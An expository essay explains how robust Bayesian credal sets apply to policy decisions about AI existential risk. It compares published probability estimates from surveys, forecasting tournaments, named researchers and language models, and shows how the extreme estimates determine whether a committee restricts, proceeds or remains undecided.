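# Choosing which published estimates of AI danger bound a credal set

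## Sets of priors and decisions about AI danger

Robust Bayesian analysis is a way of reasoning with probabilities that nobody can pin down to a single number. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, a person starts from one prior, the probability they give to a claim before counting the evidence at hand, and revises it as evidence comes in. In a robust analysis, they start from a set of priors, called a credal set, revise every one of them, and accept only the conclusions that hold across the whole set. The method suits questions on which informed people disagree widely and have no run of past cases to consult, such as how dangerous advanced AI is. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about this, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

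The danger hypothesis is the claim that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 if development proceeds as planned. A government can respond to this claim by restricting development or letting it proceed. Many real policies fall between these, but two actions are enough to show how the choice of priors affects the decision.

### Updating one prior

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a prior of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger hypothesis is true than if it is false. For two rival hypotheses the rule then takes the form given by Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*:

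posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test of whether AI systems sabotage their overseers raises an alarm with probability 80% if the danger hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4. Someone with a prior of 2% who sees an alarm moves from odds of 1/49 to 4/49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%. If the test raises no alarm, the ratio is 20/80 = 1/4, and the same person's probability drops to about 0.5%.

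Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a 2% prior are ln(1/49), about −3.89. An alarm adds ln 4, about 1.39, which gives −2.51. Log-odds are zero at even odds and negative for anything less likely than not. The same evidence shifts every prior's log-odds by the same amount, but the change in probability depends on the prior. The alarm adds five and a half percentage points to a prior of 2% and thirty to a prior of 20%.

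### The decision threshold

Whether 7.5% is high enough to justify restricting depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Doctors face a problem of the same shape when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, solves it with two costs: B for leaving a sick patient untreated and C for treating a healthy one unnecessarily. For AI, let B be the cost of proceeding when the danger hypothesis is true and C the cost of restricting when it is false. Then, if the danger hypothesis has probability p:

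expected cost of proceeding = p × B

expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) × C

Restricting has the lower expected loss when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C. This is true when the odds p/(1−p) exceed C/B, or equivalently when the probability p exceeds C/(B+C). If proceeding under danger causes 19 times as much loss as restricting needlessly, the threshold odds are 1/19 (−2.94 in log-odds) and the threshold probability is 1/(1+19), or 5%. The person with the 2% prior should therefore proceed before the test and restrict after an alarm.

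The ratio of 19 is a stipulation that many people would reject. Anyone who counts all future generations among the losses will want a much higher ratio, and so a much lower threshold, while someone who expects enormous benefits from AI may want the reverse. B also has to include only the harm that restriction would avert. If restriction could prevent only half of it, the ratio would fall to 9.5 and the threshold would rise to about 9.5%. These are real disputes about the size of the harms and benefits, and fixing the threshold at 5% sets them aside to leave only the disagreement about priors.

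### From one prior to an interval

A credal set can replace the single prior of 2% with every prior from 1% to 20%. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses credal sets to analyse rules for AI, defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability measures, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same definition. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means, roughly, that it contains its own boundary. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, the probability p that the hypothesis is true fixes the whole measure, because the hypothesis is false with probability 1 − p. A closed convex set is then an interval that includes its endpoints, the lower probability and the upper probability, which here are 1% and 20%.

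The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard way to update a credal set, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. An alarm multiplies the odds by four, from 1/99 to 4/99 at the lower end and from 1/4 to 1 at the upper end.

| | Lower end | Upper end | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
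| Probability after an alarm | 3.9% | 50% | 46 points |
| Log-odds before the test | −4.60 | −1.39 | 3.21 |
| Log-odds after an alarm | −3.21 | 0 | 3.21 |

Measured in probability, the alarm seems to have made the disagreement worse. Measured in log-odds, it has left the disagreement exactly as it was. The proof takes one line. Write a and b for the prior odds at the two ends and L for the likelihood ratio; the new distance is (ln b + ln L) − (ln a + ln L), and ln L cancels. The distance between the ends in log-odds is the width of the credal set, and for a yes-or-no hypothesis Bayes' rule never changes it, however much evidence arrives. (Both ends have to lie strictly between 0 and 1, since log-odds are infinite at certainty.)

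Evidence shifts the interval along the log-odds scale without shrinking it, which is consistent with the familiar claim that Bayesians with different priors converge as evidence accumulates. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would raise the 1% prior to 99.0% and the 20% prior to 99.96%, so the two people would now agree for most purposes. But the odds of one would still be about 25 times the odds of the other, as they were at the start. The probabilities converge because the same distance in log-odds corresponds to a smaller difference in probability near 0 or 1.

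The result also assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same for every member of the set, which is generous. When the ratio is uncertain, Walley's more general rule multiplies the lower odds by the lowest ratio and the upper odds by the highest. If the ratio for an alarm could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the interval after an alarm runs from 2% to 67%, and its width in log-odds grows from 3.21 to 4.60. The set would narrow only if the members with the lowest priors had the highest likelihood ratios, and Bayes' rule doesn't require that.

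### The committee and its origins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a set of priors as a "credal committee", in which each member holds one prior. All the members see the same evidence, and each updates by Bayes' rule without being influenced by the others. According to Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities*, whatever all the members agree on is the committee's view. If every member puts the danger hypothesis below 30%, then so does the committee. If some put it above 10% and some below, the question of whether the committee thinks it more than 10% likely has no answer.

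A set of priors can be averaged into a single prior, but that prior may not fit the choices people make. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who has defended sets of probabilities since the 1970s, discusses a well-known example in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985). An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Averaging over the possible mixes gives black a probability of 1/3, the same as red. Yet many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. Levi lets the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3, which makes both choices permissible. A defender of single priors can reply that these bettors are making a mistake, or that they suspect a trick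 from whoever is offering the bets. Levi answers that the evidence may not warrant an exact number, even for someone with perfect insight into their own beliefs. That seems at least as true of AI danger as of the urn, where the proportions of the balls have known limits.

Levi treats every member of the credal set as permissible to act on, and none as the hidden correct one. Peter Walley, the mathematician whose 1991 book shaped much of the field, likewise denies that a precise probability must lie inside the interval. He defines the interval's two ends by how a person bets. The person will bet on an event at any rate below its lower probability and against it at any rate above its upper probability. Between the two, either choice may be reasonable.

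The statistician James Berger took a more practical approach to sets of priors. His *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's test for a good answer, which is that any reasonable prior and model of the data should lead to roughly the same one.

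The arithmetic is much the same on all these views, but the standard for admitting a prior differs. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) explains that in Berger's tradition each prior should be sensible by itself. On Walley's approach the set as a whole has to be sensible, and the merits of any one member hardly matter. So someone who follows Berger and wants to include a published estimate of 0.1% or 90% has to argue that a reasonable person could hold it. Walley suggests a natural way to combine experts, which is to take the smallest of their probabilities as the lower end of the interval and the largest as the upper. He calls the result a kind of "consensus", since it is the most precise model that every expert could accept, but the two most extreme estimates alone determine the interval.

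### Three verdicts

Measure costs in units of C, the cost of a needless restriction. A member with prior p then expects restricting to save 19p − (1 − p), which simplifies to 20p − 1. For the member at 1% this comes to −0.8, so that member would rather proceed. The member at 20% expects a saving of 3 and would rather restrict. Walley's decision rule prefers one action to another only when its expected advantage is positive for every member of the set, and that leaves the following possibilities:

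- The lower probability is above 5%. Every member favours restricting, and the verdict is to restrict.
- The upper probability is below 5%. Every member favours proceeding, and the verdict is to proceed.
- The interval has 5% inside it. Some members favour each action, and the result is indecision.

The expected saving rises steadily with p, so the verdict depends only on the two ends of the interval. A hundred more estimates between 1% and 20% would change nothing, but a single estimate at 0.1% or 60% would move one of the ends.

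Indecision differs from indifference. A person with one prior of exactly 5% is indifferent, so the slightest change in the harms being weighed will settle the choice. If needless restriction becomes 1% less harmful, the threshold falls to 4.95% and that person restricts. The committee, whose priors range from 1% to 20%, remains undecided because 4.95% is still well inside its interval. Some people regard this as a defect in the whole approach, since a government has to do something. Bradley disagrees in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, which applies sets of probabilities to climate policy, arguing that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule some options out. Some rules always choose an option, but each needs a further principle, such as guarding against the worst case.

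The choice of priors can determine the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, committees with different ranges of priors could use the same hypothetical test, with a likelihood ratio of 4 for an alarm and 1/4 for silence.

| Priors in the set | After an alarm | After silence | Verdict in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.4% to 3.9% | 0.03% to 0.25% | Proceed |
| 1% to 20% | 3.9% to 50% | 0.25% to 5.9% | Indecision |
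| 20% to 50% | 50% to 80% | 5.9% to 20% | Restrict |

None of these committees has any reason to run the test for this decision, even though the test is fairly informative and the person with the single prior of 2% would have acted on its result. A stronger test could move the middle committee, but it would need a likelihood ratio above 5.2 to bring the 1% member over to restricting, or below 0.21 to bring the 20% member over to proceeding. If the interval were widened to cover both of the Forecasting Research Institute's group figures, 0.12% and 20%, the evidence for danger would need a likelihood ratio of about 44 before every member favoured restricting.

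## The published estimates and how to make them comparable

The two ends of the credal set determine the verdict, so it matters which published estimates can serve as endpoints. The estimates range from below 0.01% to above 99%, but they are not all for the same event, period or conditions. Some are for extinction and others for the death of a tenth of humanity. Some stop at 2100, some have no end date, and some assume fast AI progress. Hardly any of them match the danger hypothesis in event, date and condition at once.

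### Surveys, tournaments and panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that 2,778 researchers from six leading AI venues answered in October 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version, with 1,321 answers, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

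The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked the narrower question of whether AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range prediction tournaments) worked in teams from June to October, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The figures of 0.12% for sceptical people and 20% for concerned people come from a follow-up in April and May 2023, for which the institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned people.

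The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

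Two surveys from early 2026 polled people with a special interest in the subject. In February, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a questionnaire before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause. In March, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the researchers' question to the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer fell in a bracket centred on 50% before the talk and in one centred on 70% after it.

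In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also cite Metaculus, a public forecasting website, where the mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounts for about three of those five percentage points.

| Who answered | Date | Event | By | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Oct 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
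| 88 superforecasters, Persuasion Tournament | Jun–Oct 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, Persuasion Tournament | Jun–Oct 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| 11 sceptical and 11 concerned people, follow-up | Apr–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| AI experts, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May–Jun 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | Medians 2% and 10% |
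| 59 AI safety leaders, Summit on Existential Security | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| 89 members of a Harvard audience (Kestin and Soares) | Mar 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No date | Companies largely unimpeded | Median 50% before, 70% after |
| Metaculus forecasters | Mar 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction, any cause | 2100 | None | Mean 5%, about 3 points from AI |

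### Named individuals

Figures from named people usually travel as bare percentages. Each one in the next table goes back to the statement behind it.

| Person | Figure | Statement | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | *The Precipice*, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a century |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10% to 90% | Essay, August 2022 | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon |
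| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | About 50% | Essay, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | ABC News, July 2023 | A "catastrophic" outcome |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | Below 0.01% | Press report, April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
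| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10% to 20% | Public question session, June 2024 | His view after allowing for other people's opinions |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Axios, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | Above 10% | Press report, September 2026 | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | Post on X, October 2026 | Doom, if anyone builds superintelligence |

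Several of these figures are easy to misread. Christiano gave the 50% in an essay where he put the probability of AI takeover at only about 20%. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose odds of takeover fell outside his range, but he did not offer the range as his own estimate. Some lists also date Shane Legg's range of 5% to 50% to 2025, but Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave it in an online interview in 2011. The highest figures are the hardest to establish. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes 99% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while others quote him at 99.9% or more.

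A figure with a stated condition can at least be converted. Hubinger's ten years fall well before 2100, so his prior for the danger hypothesis must also be above 10%. Irving's 50% applies only if superintelligence arrives. If he thought its arrival by 2100 was 90% likely, and expected any catastrophe to follow before then, the figure would drop to about 45%. Amodei's "really, really badly" can't be converted this way, because nobody knows which outcomes he was including.

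### How far the question moves the answer

Similar groups of people answered several questions in the tournament and the panel, which makes it possible to estimate how much the wording affects the answers. The shifts below, in log-odds, are calculated from the published medians.

| What changes | Group | From | To | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction → death of over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% | 1.74 |
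| Extinction → death of over 10% of humanity | AI experts | 3% | 12% | 1.48 |
| Extinction by AI → extinction by any cause | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% | 0.97 |
| No condition → human-level AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 1.50 |
| Slow → rapid AI progress | AI experts | 2% | 10% | 1.69 |
| Superforecasters → AI experts, extinction by AI | Both groups | 0.38% | 3% | 2.09 |

Most of these changes move the answer nearly as far as replacing superforecasters with AI experts does. The example interval of 1% to 20% has a width of 3.21 in log-odds. If the shifts add up, changing both the event and the condition would move a superforecaster by 1.74 + 1.50 = 3.24. Two people with identical views could then give answers as far apart as the two ends of that interval. The shifts may overlap, though. Part of the 1.50 may also reflect other causes of extinction, because the conditional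 question did not require AI to be the cause.

Extinction is one of the two outcomes in the danger hypothesis, so a coherent person's prior for the hypothesis is at least as high as their estimate of extinction by AI before 2100. The tournament's extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3% are therefore lower bounds. The figures for mass death are not upper bounds, because humanity could lose control of its future without a tenth of people dying. One respondent to the summit survey, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another refused to count futures in which people deliberately hand over to AI successors that share many human values.

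Defining the event even more loosely can produce much higher estimates. The ninth wave's median expert gave 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. They surely aren't independent, but figures like these plainly describe something much milder than the end of humanity.

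The effect of the horizon is harder to isolate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the survey, prints in full the third version of the researchers' question, which added "within the next 100 years". The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell only to 14.4%. Either researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the date. In the follow-up to the tournament, however, the date seems to have mattered a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider range of severe harms, the sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 30% and the concerned group's from 20% to 40%. The gap between the groups shrank from 5.34 in log-odds to 0.44. The event and the horizon changed together, so their effects can't be separated, but the groups clearly disagree about timing. The concerned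 group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The danger hypothesis stops at 2100, so the relevant gap is 5.34.

Some of the researchers' answers are inconsistent with each other. The second version of their question asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability should be no higher than the general one. Yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The public's answers are even less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament organisers' finding that college graduates gave estimates nearly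 six orders of magnitude lower when the question came with examples of low-probability events expressed as odds. They think researchers' quantitative training may protect them from an effect that large, which is plausible but a conjecture.

### Proceeding as planned

Most estimates leave out the condition that development proceeds as planned. An unconditional forecast already allows for what the forecaster expects governments to do about the danger. A government that relies on such a forecast when deciding whether to act therefore treats its own expected action as a reason not to act. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) illustrates this with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be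 no reason to stop deflecting them.

The correction is easy to calculate given the missing beliefs. Suppose a researcher gives an unconditional 5%, thinks restrictions are as likely as not, and expects them to halve the danger. If x is the probability without restrictions, then 0.5x + 0.5(x/2) = 5%, so x is about 6.7%. If restrictions would remove the danger, x is 10%. So if restrictions help, unconditional estimates are too low for the danger hypothesis. The correction is usually smaller than the shifts from changing the event, but near a 5% threshold it could change a member's vote.

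The same reader doubted that AI has a baseline without mitigation, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. The danger hypothesis avoids this problem by including whatever safety work companies already plan. But forecasters then need to know what that work is, and Kestin and Soares' "largely unimpeded" is about the closest thing to a description of it in any of the surveys.

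### Missing and repeated opinions

The summit's median of 25% comes from people who had mostly decided already that existential risk deserved their careers, as the survey's organisers acknowledged. The Harvard audience is a more extreme case, with a median of 50% before the talk on nearly the same question to which AI researchers had answered 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference to self-selection, the added condition, the answer brackets and more than two years of AI progress, but they cannot separate these effects with their data. The follow-up's 0.12% and 20% come from groups that the organisers chose because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general.

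Selection is a concern in the broader samples too. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted from the full report that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took their survey, and *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported the criticism that it may lean towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the organisers wrote to every author they could reach, hid the topic in the invitation and paid people to respond. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human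 AI, which is some evidence against the survey having been flooded by activists.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field suggests that this unfamiliarity contributes to their lack of concern. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

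People who think the question is misguided tend not to give a number. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said only that the probability is above zero. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk in response to an open-ended question about what worried them most. This suggests that the people who publish estimates are an unusual group, though it doesn't reveal the surveyed researchers' probabilities, since a person could put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse.

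Some published estimates draw on others, so the same opinion can be counted more than once. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the highest they could respectably go. Hinton has said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he came down to 10% to 20% after taking other people's views into account. The superforecasters in the tournament and its follow-up come from a fairly small community whose members talk to each other, so their estimates of 0.38% and 0.12% are not independent.

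How much these problems matter depends on how the estimates are combined. Repeated estimates don't change an interval from the lowest to the highest, and a missing sceptic changes it only if their estimate would have been the lowest. Both problems can shift an average or a median.

### Estimates from language models

Kauk's study is a convenient test of whether borrowed estimates belong in the set. In November 2026 he asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the researchers' general question, word for word, and ran each query five times. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers. More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates. Newer models agreed more closely with each other but did not give higher figures.

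Kauk concludes that these are not independent judgments. In 18% of cases the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models' training data probably include the published estimates. But there is some evidence that the models do more than copy, because more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. These ranged from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. If capable models can partly assess their own abilities, their estimates might contain information that no human survey has. Kauk considers this possible but unproven, and suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published figures from the training data.

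Adding the middle 90% of the models' estimates to an interval from 1% to 20% would change nothing, since they all lie inside it. Using them in place of the human estimates would change the outcome of the earlier test, which shifts the odds by a factor of 4 in either direction, with a decision threshold of 5%. With the models' priors, which run from 3.5% to 15.8%, an alarm raises the lower end to 12.7%, so every member favours restricting. Silence lowers the upper end to 4.5%, so every member favours proceeding. The committee with priors from 1% to 20% remained undecided in both cases. The models' agreement would therefore make the test decisive, but they probably agree because they learned from the same material.

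This is a good reason to leave out derivative estimates unless they draw on evidence or arguments that the originals lacked. The rule should apply to people as well as language models, because an official who reads the surveys and settles on 10% has added no more to the evidence than a model that does the same.

### From a century to one system

Regulators often have to decide about a single AI system, while the estimates cover every system that anyone will build over many decades. Suppose that a forecaster gives 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and expects 50 systems powerful enough to cause one. If each has the same independent chance q of doing so, then

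1 − (1 − q)^50 = 0.10, so q = 1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.21%

which is close to simply dividing 10% by 50. An even spread is itself a guess. If only the ten most advanced systems pose any danger, each of them gets about 1%.

The same conversion turns the interval from 1% to 20% into one from 0.02% to 0.45%, far below the threshold of 5%. But the threshold has to fall too, because withholding one system involves a much smaller loss than restricting all of AI development. If the loss is a fiftieth as large and the harm from a catastrophe stays the same, the threshold odds fall from 1/19 to 1/950, a probability of about 0.1%. That lies inside the new interval, so the committee's members still disagree about whether to proceed.

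These figures are for the claim that a particular system *causes* a catastrophe. A safety test usually checks whether the system is *dangerous*, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe if it had the opportunity. A dangerous system may never cause one, because its developers catch it or because it fails. If d is the probability that a system is dangerous and c is the probability that a dangerous system goes on to cause a catastrophe, then q = d × c. With q at 0.2%, a c of 50% makes d equal to 0.4%, and a c of 1% makes d equal to 20%, which is twice the forecaster's total for the whole century. So the total is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the prior that a given system is dangerous. To derive that prior from the total, a forecaster needs to estimate how often safeguards work, and none of these surveys asked for that estimate.

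The systems may also share faults. If one training method makes either all 50 dangerous or none of them, an alarm from one is evidence about the rest, so treating them as independent would understate how informative the test is. The century-long danger hypothesis doesn't need the conversion, but a test on one system is then only indirect evidence about it.

### The case against using any estimate

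Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no estimate of the probability of extinction by AI should inform policy. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI has none. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works reasonably well for asteroid impacts, where physicists can extrapolate from the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which a forecaster might back up with a good record.

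Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot validate their estimates of events this rare. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk by a factor of a thousand without it showing in their score. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect exaggeration, because people who believe that AI is enormously powerful are the most likely to study it. Their political argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

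Grossi (2025) raises a related difficulty in *What are the odds?*, arguing that any estimate of AI doom suffers from uncertainty about what the available options would lead to and which outcomes are possible at all. This could affect Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities. The first four, 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, give a 14% chance that AI systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage by 2070, and the full chain gives a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. The multiplication is sound, but the result leaves out any route to disaster that is not in the chain.

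A defender of credal sets can accept much of this. Someone who adopts a set from 1% to 20% commits to less than someone who picks a single number in it, because they don't have to treat 5% as more credible than 15%, and they support a policy only if it is justified under every estimate in the set. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk", which is close to the robust Bayesian standard. They then add that the policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Another of their readers objected that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor require restrictions to be justified at the low end of the set, but they don't require proceeding without restrictions to be justified at the high end. They defend this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That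 is a respectable political principle for acting under indecision, but it doesn't show that the low estimates are better founded than the high ones.

The defence still takes the ends of the set from published numbers, so if those numbers are guesses, the ends are too. Taken at full strength, the argument leaves a set that runs from 0 to 1, which would remain undecided whatever the test showed. A narrower set requires a reason for excluding particular estimates, and the estimates at the extremes need justifying first.

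## Estimates near zero and near certainty

Someone who gives the danger hypothesis a prior of exactly 0 will keep it at 0 whatever the evidence, because the odds are 0 and 0 times any likelihood ratio is still 0. A prior of exactly 1 can't move either, because the odds of safety are then 0. Adding an estimate of 0 to the interval from 1% to 20% fixes the lower probability at 0, so the committee can never agree to restrict. It can still agree to proceed if reassuring evidence brings the upper end below 5%. If the added estimate is 1 instead, the committee can never agree to proceed, but it can still agree to restrict if alarming evidence raises the lower end above 5%. If the set contains both estimates, the committee will stay undecided after every test, for any decision threshold between 0 and 1.

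The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof that also covers the priors in between. For a prior p and a likelihood ratio L, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = Lp / (1 + (L − 1)p)

The updated probability is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it takes every value in between as p rises from 0 to 1. Updating therefore doesn't change a set that contains every prior from 0 to 1. The same is true if the set leaves out only 0 and 1. After an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 4, a prior of 20% rises to 50%, but a prior of 5% rises to 17%, close to where the first one started, and lower priors move up in the same way. Philosophers call this failure of a very wide set to narrow "belief inertia".

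As *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains, the usual update rule removes a member only if it gave the observed evidence a probability of 0. This is little use for the danger hypothesis, because only the catastrophe itself would remove a member that gives the hypothesis a probability of 0, and a member at 1 would stay until humanity reached 2100 unharmed.

### Priors close to 0 or 1

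A member of the set with a prior of one in a million reaches the 5% threshold for restricting only after evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53,000. Some reports attribute an estimate of 99.999999% to Roman Yampolskiy. A member with that prior falls below the threshold, where proceeding is the better option, only after evidence with a ratio of about 1.9 billion in the other direction.

With the sabotage test from the earlier examples, which shifts the odds by a factor of 4, that would take eight alarms in a row for the optimist or sixteen silences in a row for the pessimist. But those counts hold only if the results are independent, and repeated runs of one test are not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault makes the test raise an alarm every time. Then any number of alarms in a row has a probability of at least 1% even if the danger hypothesis is false, so their combined likelihood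 ratio can't exceed 100. To reach 53,000, the committee would have to put the chance of such a fault below 0.002%. Few tests deserve that much trust, so in practice a prior of one in a million behaves much like a prior of 0.

### The tails of the 2022 tournament

Some people do give figures like these. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed 163 forecasts of human extinction by AI before the end of 2100. Seven were exactly 0, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo expresses the other 156 as yearly risks, which convert to the following totals for the whole period.

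| Non-zero forecasts | Extinction by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | About 1 in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

The superforecasters' non-zero answers spanned about 11 orders of magnitude. The 29 AI experts disagreed less, and apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Across all the participants, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile was about 13.3 in log-odds, four times the width of the interval from 1% to 20%.

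Participants with very low or very high estimates had time to reconsider them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. Forecasting skill also gives little reason to discard the estimates at either extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

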